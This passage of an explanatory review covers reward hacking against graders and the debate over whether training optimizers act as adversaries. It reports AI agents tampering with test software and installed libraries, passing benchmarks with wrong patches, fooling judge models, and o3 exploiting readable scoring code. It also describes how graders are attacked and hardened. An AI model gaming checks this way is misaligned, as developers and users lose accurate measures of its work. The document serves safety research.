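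All these rates include only the exploits that somebody recognised. Moya and colleagues proved that evaluators can't identify a grader's false positives from its own record, so they need an independent check, and they miss any exploit that also passes that check. A flaw that no model has used doesn't show up at all, so Omni-Judge would have looked sound to anyone who had only watched the training run.

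Publication also biases the evidence. Researchers write up a collapse because it is striking, while developers whose runs went smoothly have little to report and those with embarrassing failures may prefer not to report them. Zhang's study is useful partly because its design and threshold were set before the results were known, which makes a finding of no harm as publishable as a finding of harm. None of the published rates is a good estimate of how often reward hacking happens in training in general.

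### Hardening graders

According to *UTBoost* (2025), OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by having 93 professional software developers screen the original SWE-bench tasks for unfair tests and unclear descriptions, then releasing the 500 that passed. Rajan's attackers found their wrong patches for tasks in this screened set.

Dan and colleagues went further with SWE-Bench Pro. Over 404 hours, 23 engineers reviewed the flagged tasks, and the project repaired or retired 480 of the 731. Whenever they changed a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the solution had to solve it from the new text alone. In 403 of the 480 tasks, the main defect made the grader reject correct work, for instance because the tests required a detail that the instructions never mentioned. In 56, the main defect made the task too easy, through weak tests or instructions that gave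 away the answer.

The new set-up also prevents some ways of cheating. The old one ran the tests in the workspace the agent had just used, so an agent could get full marks by tampering with the software that ran them. The new one copies the patch into a clean workspace first. Agents had already responded to an earlier restriction by finding another way to cheat. When network access was blocked, some that could no longer download a fix altered the installed libraries instead, and those changes did not appear in the patch.

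Rajan then attacked 100 of the 642 remaining tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5, once without and once with access to the tests. On 23 of them it produced a wrong patch that passed, and on another 35 it produced a passing patch that Rajan's checks couldn't classify. One likely reason wrong patches passed is that the engineers had added only one new check and had mostly dropped the tasks whose tests they found too weak. False positives tend to stay hidden until someone searches for them because they look like successes, while false negatives come to light when a good solution fails and someone asks why.

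A language model can write the missing tests, but in Rajan's experiment, 61.9% of the tests written to block an exploit also rejected the correct fix, replacing false positives with false negatives. A second model acting as judge reported seven tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan got better results by requiring every new test to pass on the correct fix and fail on the wrong one. This produced a working test for all 23 of the flawed SWE-Bench Pro tasks and for 290 of 324 wrong patches in a training set. Each of these tests blocks the wrong patch that prompted it, but an attacker may still find another wrong patch that passes.

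Training a judge to reject known exploits reduces its errors but doesn't remove them all. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on 160,000 examples plus 20,000 replies that contained only an opening sentence and were marked wrong. Its approval rate for the ten empty replies fell to about 0.1%, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 94.5%. It still wrongly approved Li and colleagues' strings on 2% to 10% of questions. Li and colleagues' own hardened judge prevented every collapse in 20 further training runs, and average wrong approvals on MATH fell from 655 to 42.

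Hardening a judge against one family of exploits can leave it open to others. When Li and colleagues hardened Omni-Judge, the choice of examples mattered more than their number. After hardening with ten strings spread over nine types, unseen strings fooled it on 4% of questions. With 50 strings, most of the additions came from two types, and unseen strings fooled it on nearly every question.

Some graders are hard to exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which hardening the environments of tool-using agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks. Rajan let an attacker spend an hour on each of 61 graders of scientific results, such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps, and the attacker beat none of them. Rajan then tested 40 such graders by spoiling correct outputs with scaling, noise or missing values. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results, and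 the attacks had missed all five flaws.

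## Arguments over whether an optimizer counts as an adversary

Rajan instructed language models to find patches that pass the tests without fixing the problem. A system in training gets no such instruction and becomes more likely to produce whatever has scored well. Researchers disagree about whether developers should still plan for it as they would for an attacker. Their disagreement is partly about what would produce a search for errors, and partly about how soon people could correct a grader after a system began exploiting it.

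### Selection without ill will

Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* argues that optimization can turn random errors into bad outcomes without an enemy. In one example, an agent chooses among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $100. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate picks a losing one about 90% of the time, because only the very uncertain estimates can come out very high. It loses about $17 on average, compared with $5 for a random pick and $20 for an enemy's choice.

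The estimates are right on average and nobody arranged the errors, yet the agent does almost as much damage as an enemy would, because the largest errors happen to fall on the worst actions. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the agent picks a good action 99% of the time, while an enemy would still choose a loss of $20.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to software in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his example, a program accepts one-kilobyte inputs. There are about 10^2400 possible inputs, and 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. If a billion inputs a second arrive without regard to which ones are bad, the program won't misbehave before the end of the universe, but someone who understands it may find a bad input quickly. The security expert in the dialogue says that "what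 matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part", since any process that selects for unusual states can reach them. *Optimization Amplifies* likewise argues that optimization of any kind, hostile or not, drastically changes small probabilities and small errors.

People exploit flaws in each other's rules without malice. In *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a contributor describes a role-playing game whose rules let players combine bread, garlic and a basic healing potion into an enormous explosion. The players have nothing against the organizer, but they play to win, and this ruins the battles the organizer had planned.

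Yudkowsky admits that nobody had convincingly written out the exact conditions for his argument. He credits Garrabrant with a case where it fails, in which U and V are positively correlated normal variables and picking the highest U is the best way to get a high V. He also describes a system that maximizes smiles (U) as a proxy for happiness (V). Covering everything with microscopic smiling faces would produce the most smiles but no happiness. A world of very happy people would contain more smiles than usual, though perhaps only one in 10^30 of the possible number. So U is above average where V is highest, but V is zero where U is highest, and Yudkowsky took this asymmetry as a hint about the missing condition. Kwa and colleagues, and Majka and El-Mhamdi, have since proved theorems that give conditions for particular distributions, but developers can't easily check those conditions for a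 real grader at scores it has never given.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, thinks the comparison between optimizers and attacks on classifiers is little more than an intuition pump. An attacker looks for inputs that a system handles badly, while an AI system that maximizes U looks for high values of U and may or may not land on such an input. He adds that attacks succeed too easily to be informative. If a classifier is 99% accurate and the attacker has an unrelated one that is 99.9% accurate, the attacker can look for inputs on which the two disagree, and the first classifier will be wrong on about ten out of eleven of them. Only a perfectly accurate classifier could resist every such attack.

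John_Maxwell proposes a different test, in which a program gets noisy data about an unknown function, picks one input from a permitted region, and earns the function's true value there. It may also abstain and earn zero. An attack is the unusual case in which an opponent inspects the program and leaves it only two inputs to choose from. He thinks a wider choice makes Goodhart's law easier to overcome, because the program can pick an input that people have already rated highly. He concedes that this often won't work for a real agent, since the best-rated behaviour may suit only the circumstances in which people rated it. His point holds for a program that uses its extra options cautiously, but best-of-n doesn't use them that way.

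Some of the disagreement is over what "adversarially robust" means. Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion distinguishes a strong requirement from a weak one. The strong requirement is that U should still track V when somebody tries to raise U while lowering V. The weak one is that strong selection for U should also select strongly for V. A neutral optimizer tests only the weak requirement, but the contributor suspects that the two may coincide when U and V compete for the same limited resource. For example, if an answer is limited to 300 words and each word that pleases the grader replaces a useful one, maximizing U lowers V as much as an adversary could.

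### Where the search would come from

The LessWrong discussion began with a question from a user called DragonGod, who accepted that chatbots must withstand hostile users but couldn't see who would attack a system's safety properties from inside. On this view, if a system is trying to break its own safety properties, its designers have already made a serious mistake, and preparing for the attack seems to address the wrong problem.

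One answer is that the attacker is the agent's own planning process. Suppose an agent has a network that rates how good a situation is, a model that predicts the results of actions, and a search procedure that looks for the plan with the best predicted rating. If the network greatly overrates some strange situation, the search will tend to find a plan that leads there. On this view, language models that only predict text are exempt because they don't plan. This exemption applies less widely than it used to, because developers now train language models by reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks.

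Critics object that an agent has no reason to look for errors in its own values. Suppose training has taught an agent to want diamonds, but its rating network also gives high ratings to a fake gem that is much easier to make. The agent starts planning from goals such as finding out where people mine diamonds, which lead it to geology books and jewellery shops. Making the fake requires different knowledge, which the agent would seek only if its goal were the highest possible rating. Similarly, a person who wants a million dollars doesn't normally look for ways to convince themselves that they have it.

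Defenders of the planning argument reply that a capable agent could think of the fake without examining its own values. They imagine someone who wants to save lives and decides that the best way is to freeze people's heads so that a computer can simulate them later. This person has never encountered simulated people, and in evolutionary terms the idea is a bizarre loophole, since simulated people have no genes. But the person isn't confused and sincerely counts the simulations as lives saved. Similarly, an agent whose values don't distinguish real money from counterfeit would print money and see nothing wrong. The flaw is an error only by the designers' standards, so the agent has no motive to avoid it.

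Both sides agree that if a program draws 10,000 pictures from a generator of realistic images and keeps the five that a face detector scores highest, those five will almost certainly show faces. They also agree that a search over all possible pixel arrangements would find meaningless patterns with higher scores. Keeping five pictures in 10,000 is about 11 bits of selection, and the generator restricts that selection to realistic pictures. This suggests that the critics are right about agents that choose among familiar kinds of plan. Reinforcement learning weakens the generator's protection because each round of training also changes the generator.

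Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that the problem comes from a particular design, in which one part of a system proposes plans and is motivated to get high marks from another part that grades them. He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. They behave alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer, he notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives better marks for time spent near the teacher. Eventually he finds some absurd action, such as scribbling strange symbols on a blackboard, that she would give an enormous score. The first child never looks for such actions, because they wouldn't count as working hard.

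Turner notes that a sufficiently capable planner would exploit a grader of flower-planting or tic-tac-toe as surely as a grader of human welfare, so he blames the pairing of planner and grader, not the complexity of human values. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent planner, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. By the same reasoning, he rejects designs in which an agent chooses the best of all possible plans, because the agent would have to correctly rate even the plans most likely to mislead it.

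Turner's claim doesn't cover the use of a grader to supply rewards during training. Rewards change a system's behaviour but don't necessarily make it care about rewards, so training could in principle produce the first kind of child. Critics answer that a system that repeats what worked before still needs a reliable measure of what worked. The training experiments support them, since small models with no apparent interest in a grader's verdicts still learned to write worthless answers that it accepted. In METR's tests, o3 behaved more like the second child, exploiting scoring code much more often when it could read that code. Turner gives good reason to prefer one kind of motivation, but developers don't yet have a dependable way to produce it.

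*Where Does Adversarial Pressure Come From?* tries to explain adversarial pressure without assuming that the system is a planner. Its author grants that a system which generates all possible plans and then filters them looks unnatural, since designers could have it generate plans similar to past ones. But the author argues that developers always rely on assumptions, such as that the training data contain nothing harmful. If an assumption is false, a system that gets better at learning what is true becomes more likely to discover this. For example, developers may delete every mention of something dangerous, and a clever enough system may infer it from what is missing. When an assumption is false, developers would be safer with a less capable system, and the author treats this as what makes the situation adversarial. The argument explains why false assumptions become more dangerous as systems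 improve, but it omits a step, because a system can learn that a flaw exists without tending to use it. Training that rewards using the flaw would create that tendency.

### Systems that learn from another system's scores

FAR AI, a research nonprofit, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that training commonly rewards AI systems for exploiting other systems. The paper divides most alignment proposals into a main system, which acts in the world, and helper systems, which train or check it. When the main system's reward comes from a helper, exploiting the helper is part of what training rewards. FAR AI doesn't assume that the main system is clever or hostile, and says the "adversary" may be a fairly stupid optimization process.

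FAR AI rates each proposal on how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how strong its incentive would be. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. For reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, the ability is medium and the incentive high. For imitation, in which a system copies human examples, the ability is also medium, but the incentive is low because nothing rewards the system for a high score. For auditing tools, the ability is low and the incentive medium. Even if a tool supplies no reward, developers may abandon runs that fail its checks, in which case the surviving systems are partly selected for passing.

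The main system's ability also depends on what it knows. It might know only roughly how developers evaluate it, be able to query the helper, or have the helper's full code and internal parameters. FAR AI warns against relying on secrecy because researchers have attacked many systems they couldn't inspect.

Its main evidence that helpers will be vulnerable comes from the board game Go. Researchers trained an attacking program using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, and it beat KataGo in 97% of games. Go programs train to beat opponents, so one would expect them to be robust. The result shows that a strong system can have serious weaknesses, but the attacker trained specifically to beat KataGo, so the result doesn't show that a system with another purpose would find them. FAR AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers will solve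 this kind of vulnerability before AI transforms society and a 35% chance that they never will.

One reply to the essay accepts that any fixed reward model will fail under enough optimization pressure but argues that developers don't need a robust one, because they usually keep collecting human judgements during training. If the system starts to exploit a flaw, people see the bad outputs and their judgements correct the reward model. The reward model therefore only has to be accurate about the kind of output the system currently produces, and a less robust model just requires more human feedback. The reply also predicts that failures of this kind would be obvious and commercially costly, so developers would fix them early.

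FAR AI's side of the exchange concedes much of this but doubts that people could supply enough feedback in time. If each correction fixes only one exploit, the number of corrections could be enormous. Today's models mostly draw on abilities learned from human writing, whereas a system meant to outperform people may need much longer reinforcement learning, which would give it more opportunities to exploit the reward model between corrections. A wrongly rewarded habit might also outlast its correction if later training taught the system to hide the habit instead of dropping it. FAR AI's side suggests training a system for a while, collecting human judgements of its outputs, updating the reward model, and then restarting the system from its earlier state. The final system would then never have been rewarded for the outputs that people rejected.

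Corrections would have to come quickly, since one flawed grader in Egashira and colleagues' experiments came to accept almost everything within about 50 training steps. The reply depends more on its other condition, that people can recognize the bad outputs, because raters who are misled by a system do not correct it.

### Rare failures and findable failures

In 2016, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, split the problem in two while considering how to build a capable system by combining many copies of a weaker one. If a task has ten parts and each copy fails on 1% of parts, the whole task fails almost 10% of the time. He called the problem of reducing such failures reliability amplification.

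His method is a version of the repetition code. Three copies discuss a question, each proposes an action, and they vote on which proposals are acceptable. If each copy goes wrong independently with probability ε, two or more go wrong with probability about 3ε². For ε = 1% that is 0.03%, and the ten-part task would fail about 0.3% of the time.

Voting on actions is harder than voting on bits because many different actions may be acceptable. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies that choose different good answers can't recognize each other's answers as good, voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%. The copies also need similar abilities, since a much cleverer faulty copy could steer the other two.

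The method works only if failures don't depend on the question. If each copy fails 90% of the time on a particular question, the majority fails 97% of the time, so voting makes things worse. For such questions Christiano defined a separate problem, security amplification, in which he measures security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system fail. The proportion of bad inputs matters less, because even a tiny proportion is dangerous if they are easy to find, while a large number is harmless if finding one would take an infeasible search.

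Christiano illustrates this with a system that fails whenever it encounters the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about the flaw, so nobody can filter out the phrase. His proposal divides the reading of a message among many copies of the system, so that one copy sees a single word and others see only descriptions of the sentence's structure. An attacker must then get the copies to produce the phrase themselves, which the copies can make difficult by choosing their words partly at random. This randomness serves the same purpose as the secret shuffle that protects a transmitted word. Christiano later wrote that this technique can't work on its own, though he still thought the general approach plausible.

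He also argues that a learner should be able to tolerate rare overseer failures during training. If an overseer gives rewards between 0 and 1 and fails 1% of the time, the average reward for any action changes by at most 0.01. An action that deserves 0 earns at most 0.01 on average, and one that deserves 0.9 earns at least 0.89, so the learner should still avoid the bad action.

This is correct if the overseer's failures are random and the learner responds to average rewards. If the overseer always misjudges a particular 1% of actions, a worthless action among them can earn a reward of 1 every time. Best-of-n selects on single scores, not averages, so one mistaken high score is enough to make it pick a bad action. Christiano adds that real training never optimizes perfectly, so some chance of a bad decision remains even when the rewards are nearly right.

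### The comparison with computer security

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejects the advice to think about alignment the way security experts think about software. If a security measure blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers soon learn to use the other 1%, and the measure becomes almost useless. Pope thinks an alignment method that produces a well-behaved system 99% of the time is nearly a complete solution, because the training algorithm doesn't study the method and adapt to defeat it. Users do attack deployed chatbots, but he says a chatbot doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards its own weaknesses.

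Pope also notes that people aren't perfectly robust. Torture or starvation could drive almost anyone to act badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values, because people try to avoid such situations. The corresponding standard for an AI system would be to avoid inputs that would corrupt it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* similarly focuses on the inputs a system encounters rather than all conceivable ones. It acknowledges that a system with some long-term goals might still find a harmful plan that its other motivations permit, and that nobody has yet worked out how to make good motivations carry over to new situations on the first critical attempt.

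Critics reply that training searches for a system that scores well, and the system it finds may itself be intelligent and have the wrong goals. Pope agrees that developers would then face an adversary, but disagrees about how likely this is. He thinks the way to prevent it is to study ordinary training, which has no intentions. His critics think that most choices of reward and data would produce a system with the wrong goals, and that developers therefore need a security expert's caution when making those choices.

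Pope's 99% argument works best for a single method applied to a single kind of system, but graders stay in use while the systems change. Rajan's newer attacking model beat the same tests far more often than the older one, and on SWE-Bench Pro some agents found a new way to cheat after they could no longer use the old one. The effect on the benchmark's designers was much like that of attackers adapting to a defence, although no one was plotting against the benchmark.

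The two sides give similar design advice. MIRI's dialogue compares ways of protecting a file of passwords. A programmer could encrypt the file and hide the key, then hide a second key that protects the first, and so on, but the computer could still recover the passwords, and so could a determined intruder. It is better to store only a one-way transformation of each password, which can be used to check a login without revealing the password. Similarly, the dialogue recommends never running a search that would do harm if it succeeded. Turner relies on the same principle when he rejects planners that try to impress a grader. The two sides disagree about how easily developers can build a useful system that runs no such search.

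### An optimizer beside the channel models

The channel theorems make some of these disputes more precise, because the damage an adversary can do depends on what it knows, what it can compute, and how many errors it is allowed to cause. The table compares Hamming's adversary with a system that learns from scores and with an agent that can plan and inspect its grader.

| Condition | Hamming's adversary | Reinforcement learning on scores | Planning agent that can read its grader |
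|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the flaws | Knows the code and the transmitted word | Learns only from the scores of outputs it has tried | May find flaws by reading, before trying any |
| Limit on errors | A fixed fraction of the bits | None: one flaw can recur in every output | None |
| Aim | To make the receiver wrong | To raise U | To raise U, if the agent cares about its score |
| Search power | Unlimited | Outputs the system sometimes produces, and others that training gradually makes likely | Depends on the agent's ability, tools and time |
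| Secrecy of the grader | None in the basic model; a shared secret restores the rate for random noise | Partial, but each score reveals a little | None |
| Chance to correct | None: the receiver decodes once | Developers can update the grader during training | Depends on whether people review actions before they take effect |

A system that learns only from scores has less information than Hamming's adversary and searches less thoroughly. This is why many known flaws do no harm in training. For example, a small model never wrote the strings that fool Omni-Judge. Most of that protection disappears when an agent can read its grader. Neither kind of system has a limit on the number of errors, so both are worse than Hamming's adversary in this respect.

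An optimizer's aim matters less than the word "adversary" suggests. Whenever everything the grader greatly overrates is worthless, a maximizer of U does as much harm as an enemy would.

The table leaves out a difference in who chooses what. On a channel, the sender chooses a message and the adversary then chooses the errors. A grader's errors usually exist before the system chooses an output. The closest equivalent in information theory is a code that decodes 99% of messages correctly and always fails on the rest. Someone who sends messages without regard to which ones fail will seldom see a failure, but an opponent who picks the message can cause one every time. The code's designer can fix this by dropping the 1% of messages that fail, which reduces the information per message by about a hundredth of a bit. The designer can in principle find those messages by calculation, but nobody has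 a comparable list of the outputs that a grader misjudges.

An optimizer normally chooses among errors already in its grader, and careful work on the grader can remove some of them beforehand. A system that can alter its grader, as agents could on the original SWE-Bench Pro, can instead create errors wherever they raise its score. A system that persuades its human raters to judge differently would have a similar power. Removing flaws in advance doesn't help against such systems. The remedy is to keep the grader out of the system's reach, as Dan and colleagues did.
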